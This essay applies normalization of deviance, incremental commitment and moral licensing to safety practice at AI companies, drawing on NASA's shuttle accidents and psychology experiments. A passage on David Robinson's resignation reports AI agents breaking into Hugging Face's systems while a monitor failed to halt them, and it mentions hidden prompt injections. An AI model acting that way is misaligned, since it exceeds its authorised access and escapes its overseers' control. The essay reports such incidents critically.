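An employee who loses sight of an ethical question may still have colleagues who would recognize it, unless the whole group has changed its mind about what counts as acceptable. Normalization of deviance is a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 even though its engineers had known for years about a fault in the booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

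### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Workers built each booster by stacking and joining segments. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint to keep burning gas in, and a layer of putty protected the rings from the heat. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The first departure from that original standard came on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981.

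| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick | Gaps in the putty were to blame, and flights could continue |
| February 1984 | Rings in two joints had eroded | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints | Cold made this more likely, but the condition was acceptable |
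| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had failed to seal and the second had eroded | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Vaughan found that the engineers followed much the same sequence each time. They acknowledged that something unexpected had happened, studied it, found an explanation, formally accepted the risk and flew again. The explanation then became part of the evidence for the next flight. By 1984 discussion centered on how much erosion a ring could survive, and hardly anyone still asked why the rings were eroding. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had responded to the damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

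Vaughan first suspected that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly broken safety rules. She changed her mind when she learned that the waivers she had taken for violations were a procedure the rules allowed. Engineers presented the seal problem at readiness reviews, answered hostile questions and signed the forms. Her central point is that they were following the standards of their workplace, so they did not feel they were crossing a line.

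On the evening of January 27, 1986, with an unusually cold night forecast, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the Challenger launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and that Thiokol had told them for years that the joints were safe. They expected numbers, as they did at every review, and the engineers could not prove that cold would make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes in private. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

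Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, saw the danger and argued against launching until their managers stopped responding. Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. He later told the commission that he had had his say and would not dispute a manager's right to decide. In the terms used for personal tripwires, Boisjoly noticed the problem, judged it correctly and objected, but he had not planned what to do if the objection failed, and the normal procedure didn't provide a next step.

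### Columbia and the hospital ward

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which there were adequate pictures. With each safe landing, engineers and managers came to see foam loss more as a repair job between flights and less as a danger to the crew. Two launches before the disaster, a piece from the same part of the tank had dented a booster, and managers decided not to classify it as an anomaly.

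Vaughan worked with the board, which compared the two accidents at length. By the time of the second accident, NASA had reorganized its safety program in response to Challenger, and her book had been out for seven years. This suggests that knowing about the pattern is not enough to prevent it.

Researchers have also applied the idea to medicine. *Tubing Misconnections* (Simmons, Symes et al., 2011) collected 116 published cases in which hospital staff had connected a feeding tube to a line running into a patient's vein, often with fatal results. This was possible because both kinds of tube used the same connectors. Experts had long recommended connectors that would not fit together, but hospitals and manufacturers had made little progress. Nurses worked with these tubes every day and nearly always connected them correctly, so the hazard came to seem like an ordinary part of the job. The study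 can't show how often the mistake happened, because it included only published cases.

### Drift or learning?

All of this evidence begins with a disaster or an injury, which makes hindsight a serious problem. Once a shuttle has exploded, every earlier decision about its seals looks like a step towards the explosion. Vaughan tried to correct for this by reconstructing what people knew at each date. But she still chose a case that ended badly. Engineers constantly find small departures from a design and correctly judge them harmless. Researchers rarely study those decisions, so we don't know how many accepted anomalies there are for each one that kills somebody.

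A group, like a person relaxing a personal limit, can also have good reasons to relax a standard. The first version is often a guess that turns out to be too strict.

One way to tell the difference is to calculate how much risk a safe record can rule out. If each flight has a probability p of disaster and the flights are independent, the probability of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. NASA had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last. Even if the risk had been 12% per flight, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of 24 safe flights (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). The record alone therefore could not rule out a risk that no one would have knowingly accepted. An AI developer with 12 safe releases has even less evidence, since the same calculation shows that its record is compatible with a 22% risk per release. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but each new model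 is usually more capable than the last.

It also matters whether the group has an explanation that makes correct predictions. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, objected to the claim that a ring eroded a third of the way through had a "safety factor" of three. Since the design called for no erosion, he argued, any erosion was a sign that the engineers didn't understand the joint. In 1984 the engineers had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but the following year they found 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint. A group that was learning would have taken this as a reason to doubt its whole account of the seals, but NASA treated it as more damage that shuttles had survived.

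### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, as he recounts in passages translated in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

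Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". By his account, the company "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI tightened its security afterwards, but the defenses soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand.

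He believed AI companies need the kind of care found at nuclear plants and large airports, where backup safeguards and patient planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices but were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes.

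OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Pusateri also listed changes in progress, including tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

Robinson's complaint differs from Vaughan's theory. NASA relaxed its standard that gas should not touch the rings, whereas Robinson says OpenAI kept the same method while the possible harm from each failure grew. A company can thus become more dangerous without departing from its normal practice.

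NASA's history also complicates his remedy, because redundancy reduces risk only if people treat the loss of one layer as a reason to stop. The shuttle program had layers of review and careful planning, and the joint had a spare ring. Engineers accepted damage to the first ring partly because they trusted the second, even after NASA formally stopped counting it as a dependable backup in 1982.

Robinson's own views moved in the opposite direction from what normalization would predict. He joined OpenAI in 2023 skeptical of both AI's promise and its catastrophic risks, and left unable to dismiss the arguments about catastrophe, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026). Josh Marshall, who wrote the piece, suspected that Robinson had also absorbed some of the company's assumptions, because it is hard to work somewhere for three years without doing so.

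### Have standards at AI developers loosened?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies have come to trust the output of language models because they have not yet suffered a major attack as a result. They trust it even though attackers can hide instructions in the text that a model reads. His essay argues by analogy, and testing the idea properly would require a record of the same practice at the same company over several years.

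The best public record of that kind is about testing time. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside groups had only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The shorter testing time could therefore reflect a greater tolerance for risk or a better process, and Anthropic's decision to lengthen the interval between its tests from three months to six is ambiguous in the same way. To settle the question, someone would have to run the old, slow tests on a recent model and see whether they caught anything that the quick ones missed.

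Other evidence shows a gap between promises and practice without showing drift. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team working on how to keep very capable AI under control. Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%. If the team never received its fifth, the company had no established practice that could erode. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, did describe a change over time when he resigned in May 2024, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Robinson made a similar complaint more than two years later. The problem may have persisted or become worse, and two resignations are not enough evidence to tell which.

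There is also good evidence of standards holding or tightening. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Constantin noted that in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. NASA, by contrast, went ahead with the Challenger launch in 1986. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused its general release of new advanced models, though the company had rewritten its safety policy earlier that year in ways that critics saw as a retreat. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

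These decisions were made under intense public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. NASA also became more careful after Challenger, but later came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle. A better test of the AI companies will be whether they still cancel launches after a couple of quiet years.

Management can also change accepted practice suddenly. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the end of September 2026. In their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they had worked with outside experts in ways that were normal at the time. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." OpenAI says that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned its safety commitments,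 according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter also describes staff investigating the Hugging Face incident while the company was still writing the relevant policies. NASA's engineers had a written design standard to depart from, but a new field may have none, and then whatever people did last time becomes the standard.

### A limit that moves with the practice

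Suppose an employee resolves, "I will object if we depart from normal practice", and takes this to mean cutting outside testing by more than a week from one release to the next. Testing starts at six weeks, and the company shortens it by half a week with each release. After six releases, testing lasts three weeks and the employee has never had a reason to object. Nobody has to rationalize anything, and the employee may apply the limit perfectly every time. A colleague who joins at that point will take three weeks as normal and might sincerely object to a proposal for two.

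The limit would work better with a fixed reference point, such as "I will object if outside testing lasts less than six weeks, the period we used in January 2026." The employee could then see that the first cut to the testing period had crossed the limit. Six weeks might be more than a later model needs if the tests improve, so the employee could also write down at the start what would justify a shorter period. For example, a trial in which the faster tests found everything that the slower ones did would count, but a string of releases in which nothing went wrong would not.

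Even a fixed number fails in the situation Robinson described, where the practice stays the same but the stakes rise. Six weeks of testing may be plenty for a model that drafts emails but far too little for one that can break into another company's computers. An employee worried about this would have to tie the limit to what the model can do, for example by objecting to the release of any model that has a dangerous new ability but no new safeguard.

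## Incremental commitment: when each step is close to the last

Incremental commitment is the way each small step a person takes makes the next, slightly larger one easier to take and harder to refuse. An employee can keep a clear limit in mind for years and still gradually approach it this way. In the shuttle program, a whole organization's standard moved, but incremental commitment works through a person's own past actions, so it can weaken someone's limit even if their colleagues never change their minds.

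One explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Macmillan's textbook chapter *7.5 Compliance* summarizes the theory as saying that people who freely do something often adopt attitudes that fit what they did. A researcher who agrees to help with one rushed launch may conclude that they don't much mind rushed launches. People also like to seem consistent. If step ten is almost the same as step nine, anyone who refuses step ten has to explain what is wrong with it that wasn't wrong with step nine. There may be no such difference, in which case they have to admit to colleagues that they should all have stopped earlier.

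The same forces can support a limit, as they may have done for the Palermo students who had already refused the professor.

### From a small request to a large one

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported two experiments with householders in California. In the first, they phoned women and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing its products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

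In the second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed when this was the first request, but 76% agreed if they had accepted a tiny safe-driving sign two weeks earlier. Nearly half agreed even if they had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. *The safe-driving sign study*, by a teacher who reread the paper, questions whether the sign experiment illustrates the effect in the way people usually claim.

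Macmillan reports that the foot-in-the-door technique often doubles or triples the share of people who agree, which fits the original experiments better than the later ones. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Pooled estimates of the correlation are generally between 0.1 and 0.2, and a correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to raising agreement from 42.5% to 57.5%. So agreeing to one small favor makes people modestly more likely, on average, to agree to a larger one. An employee may take dozens of small steps, but these studies don't show whether the effects add up.

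Macmillan's *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests* explains that the effect occurs because a first "yes" can create a commitment to the person asking or to the cause. An employee at an AI developer who likes their manager and believes in the company's mission may feel both.

### Where people stopped in Milgram's experiments

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that.

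In the first version, all 40 participants went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to the end. The man pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then fell silent. Nine of the 14 people who stopped did so at one of those two points. In later versions, participants could hear the man's protests. Dominic Packer reanalyzed eight of these experiments in 2008 and found that people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out.

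In Milgram's obedience experiments, each switch raised the voltage by the same amount, so the voltage alone gave participants no particular reason to stop at one switch instead of the next. They tended to stop when something new happened. An employee could likewise tie a limit to a distinct event, such as the first time the company overrules its outside testers, instead of to a point on a gradual scale.

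Milgram's results can't show how much the small steps contributed to obedience, because he never ran a version that began with a severe shock. The experimenter's authority also influenced participants throughout.

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested commitment when nobody was giving orders. Business students played a financial officer who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some then learned that their chosen division had done badly, and had another $20 million to split between the two divisions. On average, they gave the chosen division about $13 million. Students who got the same bad news about somebody else's choice gave the chosen division about $9 million. Staw proposed that people invest more to justify their original decision. A safety researcher who has spent three years defending a company to skeptical friends has a similar decision to justify, and resigning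 would suggest that the friends were right.

### Slippery slope or steep cliff?

In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and colleagues (2015) ran four studies and found that people cheat more when temptation grows gradually. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, the self-persuasion that Bandura described. A small indiscretion is easy to excuse, and the same excuse can then be used for a slightly larger one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the team prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat.

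In 2016 Neil Garrett and colleagues looked for a cause in the brain. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, describes the experiment. Participants repeatedly estimated how much money was in a jar of pennies, and in some rounds they could gain by giving a false estimate. As their self-serving lies grew over the session, the amygdala's response shrank, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in lying on the next round. The natural interpretation is that lying felt less bad each time, but Raliza Stoyanova of the research funder Wellcome cautioned in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’* that further work would have to establish whether a blunted emotional response was responsible.

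Dishonesty doesn't always grow with repetition. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, it tended to decline over time. The researchers suggested that payment might explain why their result differed from that of Garrett's team, since they paid for every correct round and Garrett's team paid for one round chosen at random. The decline was an exploratory finding, so it may have been due to chance.

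The most direct challenge comes from *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017). In four studies, people were more likely to commit serious corruption when they could do so straight away than when they had started with a minor form. The payoffs were the same, and people's judgements of the acts did not explain the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Nils Köbis suggested that people may be reluctant to act corruptly again and again, especially in quick succession, whereas a single large bribe requires them to overcome their conscience only once.

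These results conflict less than they seem to. *Who Doesn't?*, a 2015 study, describes a bidding game in which a player could bribe a minister with a private vacation. In the stepwise version, players could offer the vacation only if they had already chosen a milder, ambiguous favor. Suppose 40% of players choose the favor and 60% of those go on to offer the vacation. Then 24% of all players offer the vacation. If 35% offer it when they can do so directly, the direct version leads more players to the serious bribe, even though most players who take the first step in the stepwise version also take the second. Extra steps give honest people more chances to stop, though people who continue may still find each step easier.

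Gradual change gives an AI employee more chances to object, but anyone who lets several pass may find it harder to object later. An employee who watches only for slow drift could also be unprepared for a single large request, such as approving an untested release because a huge contract depends on it. Decisions may also come months apart, which is long enough to get used to one step before facing the next.

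### How newcomers learn to go along

Organizations can lead people through a series of steps without anyone planning it. In 2003 Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described three ways newcomers come to take part in corruption. In the incremental route, the newcomer does something slightly dubious, justifies it and moves on to something worse. In co-optation, rewards make the newcomer see a practice more favorably, often without the newcomer noticing. In compromise, the newcomer does something questionable to get out of a real dilemma and so becomes involved in the corruption.

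All three could affect a new safety researcher. First they agree to summarize a worrying test result in one line because the full report is long. Next they join the launch team, which gives them influence they value, and they begin to see the team's side. Then a manager offers to fund their next safety project if they don't delay this release. The researcher accepts because the project might do more good than the delay, and they may be right. But when a colleague objects to a later release, the researcher will already have helped approve this one.

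Ethics Unwrapped quotes two people who saw such a process from the inside. Cynthia Cooper, who exposed the accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom, wrote that people lose their ethical footing "one step at a time". A soldier at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused inmates, judged each day against the one before it. She described being shocked by what she saw one day and then seeing something worse the next, and wrote, "Well, it seems like the day before was not so bad".

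Ashforth and Anand based their theory on cases of fraud, bribery and similar wrongdoing, and they did not measure how often newcomers resist. Most of what AI staff do is legal, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is harmful. That makes a bad step harder for a newcomer to recognize, but going along with colleagues is also less likely to be a mistake.

### A relative limit and a fixed one

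The soldier's way of judging has a mathematical consequence. Suppose a company tests one model for 10 weeks before release and cuts the testing time by 15% with each later release.

| Release | Weeks of testing | Cut since the previous release | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 | | |
| First | 8.5 | 1.5 weeks (15%) | 15% |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.3 weeks (15%) | 28% |
| Third | 6.1 | 1.1 weeks (15%) | 39% |
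| Fourth | 5.2 | 0.9 weeks (15%) | 48% |
| Fifth | 4.4 | 0.8 weeks (15%) | 56% |

An employee who objects only when a release gets over 20% less testing than the previous one will never object, even when testing lasts a single day. If the employee instead objects when testing falls below five weeks, they will do so at the fifth cut.

In general, if testing starts at T₀ weeks and each release cuts it by a fraction c, the testing time after n cuts is

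Tₙ = T₀ × (1 − c)ⁿ

Testing falls below a fixed limit of L weeks after n cuts, where n is the smallest whole number greater than ln(L/T₀) / ln(1 − c). Here that expression is ln(0.5) / ln(0.85) ≈ 4.3, so the fifth cut crosses the limit. With cuts of 5%, it would take 14 cuts. Smaller cuts delay crossing a fixed limit but can't prevent it. But whether a change crosses a relative limit depends on how the company divides it up. If the company had made the first two cuts together, testing would have fallen by 28% and the first employee would have objected.

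The formula shows when the fixed limit is crossed, but incremental commitment makes it harder for the employee to act on it. The fifth cut removes about five and a half days of testing, the smallest reduction so far, and the employee said nothing when the first removed ten and a half. A manager could fairly ask why this one matters so much, and "I decided on five weeks before I joined" may sound arbitrary. Telling the manager about the limit at the first cut, when testing was still well above it, would help. The employee could also set an earlier limit with a milder response, such as asking for a written justification once the total cut passes 25%. That limit would apply at the second release and put a first objection on record.

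### Did safety research drift into building more capable AI?

The most detailed claim that something like this has happened in AI concerns safety researchers. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment research gradually turned into research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Ngo says the original plan was to advance it faster than capabilities.

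Alignment researchers at OpenAI first used human feedback to train simple programs in toy environments. They then applied the method to language models, which made them much more useful. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that safety research needed models strong enough to discuss human values, and led the effort to build larger ones. Another team taught a model to browse the internet, partly because they expected that looking things up would make it more honest. Ngo describes that project as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. The latest step is to automate alignment research, which Ngo considers very similar to automating capabilities research.

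Each project resembled the last, and each had a safety rationale. Ngo thinks such rationales are easy to invent, because anyone can imagine a future in which their work turns out to help. An earlier post in the series, *What just happened*, criticizes "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning treating an outcome as so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters. This reasoning is closer to Köbis's cliff, since someone who reasons this way can skip the small steps.

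Ngo also points out that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's move from holding back to pushing the frontier of AI, and takes this as a sign of "frog-boiling", after the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water. But staff may have left without giving this reason, or have concluded that the change was right. Ngo suggests that employees could have responded more easily if Amodei had publicly stated the original intention, which would have given them a fixed point of comparison.

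Ngo's best evidence of erosion may be personal. Ngo had voted strongly against an old article that questioned the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and was horrified to discover this when rereading it while writing the post. The motive for the vote was probably fear of alienating OpenAI. But the history as a whole relies on one participant's interpretation of other people's motives. Ngo had claimed that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper, but withdrew the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed it.

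Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that the distinction between alignment and capabilities was never clean, and that researchers have to study simple methods before they can understand complicated ones. Marks would have made many of the choices that Ngo criticizes, and agreed that if those choices had made things worse, that would be a reason to change course. But Marks thought Ngo had not shown that they did. For example, today's models mostly refrain from causing havoc and write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor.

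Other replies questioned whether anyone had drifted at all. One reader of the earlier post thought capabilities had advanced faster simply because they were easier to advance. Another thought deep disagreement about strategy explained more than self-deception did. An OpenAI researcher recalled telling colleagues at the time that the safety case for the browsing project was poor, so at least one person there had noticed the problem. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that safety researchers probably had too little influence to change the outcome, since companies that cared less about safety were close behind.

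One reply offered measurements from a paper called *Safetywashing*, which had found that about half of the safety benchmarks tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities. A model could therefore score better on many "safety" tests just by becoming more capable. This supports Ngo's claim that the boundary is blurred, but it can't show that the boundary moved over time or that the work did more harm than good.

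This makes "I will only do safety research" a weak limit. Each new project can qualify because it resembles the last one, and even an honest researcher may be unable to say where safety research ends. *Safetywashing* recommends that researchers report how closely their safety metrics track general capabilities. A researcher could use that figure to set a firmer limit, for example by deciding to leave any project whose only evidence of progress is a score that rises whenever models become more capable.

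## Moral licensing: when past good deeds excuse the next choice

Doing good might also weaken a person's ethical limits. Moral licensing is the tendency to allow oneself a worse act after a good one. For example, a researcher who spent the spring building safeguards might approve a rushed release in the summer because they feel they have already done their part. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on moral licensing and related effects, but many attempts to repeat the experiments have failed.

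### Credit and credentials

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe two explanations for moral licensing in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. The first is that good deeds earn moral credit. Good deeds raise a person's opinion of their own morality above the level they are comfortable with, so they feel able to do something wrong. The second is that good deeds serve as moral credentials, evidence of good character that makes a doubtful act look innocent.

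Suppose a company wants to cut outside testing from six weeks to four. A researcher using moral credit would know that the cut crosses their ethical limit but not act, and might think, "We shouldn't do this, but I got the last release delayed by a month, so I can let this one go." With moral credentials, the researcher would never judge that the limit had been crossed, because they would think, "I'm the person who got the last release delayed, so if I think four weeks is enough, it can't be because I'm careless."

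The explanations also differ in which acts they predict a good deed can excuse. Credentials should excuse an act only if it is ambiguous and related to the good deed. Having fought for longer tests could then excuse a short test but not a false expense claim, while credit could excuse both. But theorists expect credit to fail when an act is plainly wrong and contradicts the earlier good deed, because the person would look like a hypocrite.

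### The original experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, some students marked five statements such as "Most women are not really smart" as right or wrong. Others judged milder versions about "some" women, which are harder to reject, and a third group saw no statements. All 200 then imagined hiring someone to negotiate with building contractors for a cement company, and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral and higher scores favored a man, men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women's answers did not differ between the groups.

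In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white woman or a black man for some students and a white man for the rest. Students then considered either the cement job or a post in a racist police force. Those whose strongest applicant had been the woman or the black man showed a stronger preference for a man in the cement job or a white officer in the police post than the other students did (4.8 against 4.4). Their earlier choice was weak evidence that they were unprejudiced, since they had only picked the best-qualified applicant.

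The third experiment, with 30 students, tested whether anyone else had to know about the good deed. Students with credentials averaged 4.8 with a new experimenter who had not seen their first choice, and 4.9 with the original one. Those without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves, but the evidence is weak because each group had about ten students.

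Monin and Miller thought credentials made people more comfortable acting on an attitude they already had, rather than giving them a new desire. A license would therefore not affect a researcher who has no desire for a release to go ahead.

### How the evidence weakened

In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average moral licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, there is about a 59% chance that a random person who has just done something good will behave worse than a random person who hasn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Published studies tended to find larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggested that journals favored positive results.

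Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways, using 76 results from the earlier meta-analyses. The first method relies on the fact that small studies usually have to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. If journals reject the rest, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. The line that best fitted the data was:

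estimated effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with about 45 participants has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the line predicts an effect of 0.36. With 400 participants, the standard error is about 0.1 and the prediction falls to 0.09. For a perfectly precise study, the line predicts −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16). The second method models how much more likely journals are to publish significant results, and gave a corrected effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

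Large replications also found little evidence of moral licensing. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated Monin and Miller's work with more than 3,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second Princeton experiment online with 932 Americans. It found almost no effect for ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

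To test the field more broadly, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran randomly chosen studies with 2.5 times as many participants. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the replications, only two findings (8%) did, one of them only marginally significant, while 20% showed the opposite and 72% showed no significant effect. The team could include only studies that worked online, which may have affected the results.

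*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. The table shows the effect in standard deviations before and after correcting for publication bias.

| Who could see the participant's choices | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
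| Nobody | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Other people were nearby but not watching | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Someone watched or would see the answers | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues suggest that a good deed earns a person a good reputation, which then protects them if they behave slightly worse in front of the same people. This would explain why so many online replications failed. But it fits poorly with the third Princeton experiment, in which the new experimenter knew nothing about the good deed. The bottom row also includes only 11 results from 546 participants, and its corrected estimate could plausibly range from 0 to 0.79. The experiments differed in other ways too, so being watched may not be the cause.

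The best current estimate is that a good deed has almost no licensing effect when nobody is watching. When people are observed, the effect may be about half a standard deviation, but it could be close to zero. The average across all settings is probably below 0.2 standard deviations.

### When good deeds lead to more good deeds

The opposite of licensing is moral consistency, in which one good deed makes another more likely. It was more common than licensing in Donnelly and colleagues' replications. *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, by Rotella and Barclay, reports that people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than those who recalled a bad or neutral one. The foot-in-the-door effect is also a form of moral consistency when both requests are for a good cause.

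*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Mullen and Monin, suggests that the effect of a good deed depends on how people think about it. Those who connect the deed with their values tend to stay consistent, while those who think concretely about what they have accomplished tend to treat it as license to behave worse. Individual studies have also linked consistency to deeds that required sacrifice or happened long ago, and licensing to deeds that required little sacrifice or were recent.

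Ferguson and colleagues tested some of these ideas on 217 results from 31,242 participants. They found no significant difference between studies that drew attention to people's identity and those that drew attention to their behavior. But good deeds that people had actually performed tended to produce consistency, while imagined ones tended to produce licensing. This is encouraging for safety researchers, whose good deeds are real and often take years. The type of study may explain some of the difference, though, because the foot-in-the-door studies all used real deeds and found unusually strong consistency.

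Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that measured bad behavior, such as cheating, where the effect was 0.25. It did not appear in studies that measured whether people did less good. An employee's silence about a breach could count as either bad behavior or doing less good. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that no existing theory readily explains the whole pattern.

They also pooled 132 results on what people do after behaving badly. People tended to compensate by doing something good (an effect of 0.27), and one bad act did not reliably lead to another under any conditions. This fits poorly with the idea of a slippery slope, although most of these studies looked at two acts rather than a long series. A researcher who regrets approving a release might therefore volunteer for extra safety work. The extra work could do real good, but it might also relieve the discomfort that would otherwise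 have led them to object next time.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

People who honestly disclose a conflict of interest might then feel licensed to act dishonestly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who had a financial reason to mislead the people they advised. Disclosing the conflict could make their advice more biased. Listeners discounted the advice, but generally by less than they should have, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

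Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because they had warned their listeners, or may have exaggerated strategically because they expected listeners to discount their advice. The second explanation has nothing to do with good deeds, so the result is only partial evidence of licensing. The same team examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In an experiment on house prices, advisers again inflated their recommendations more after disclosure, and the people estimating the prices again failed to discount them enough.

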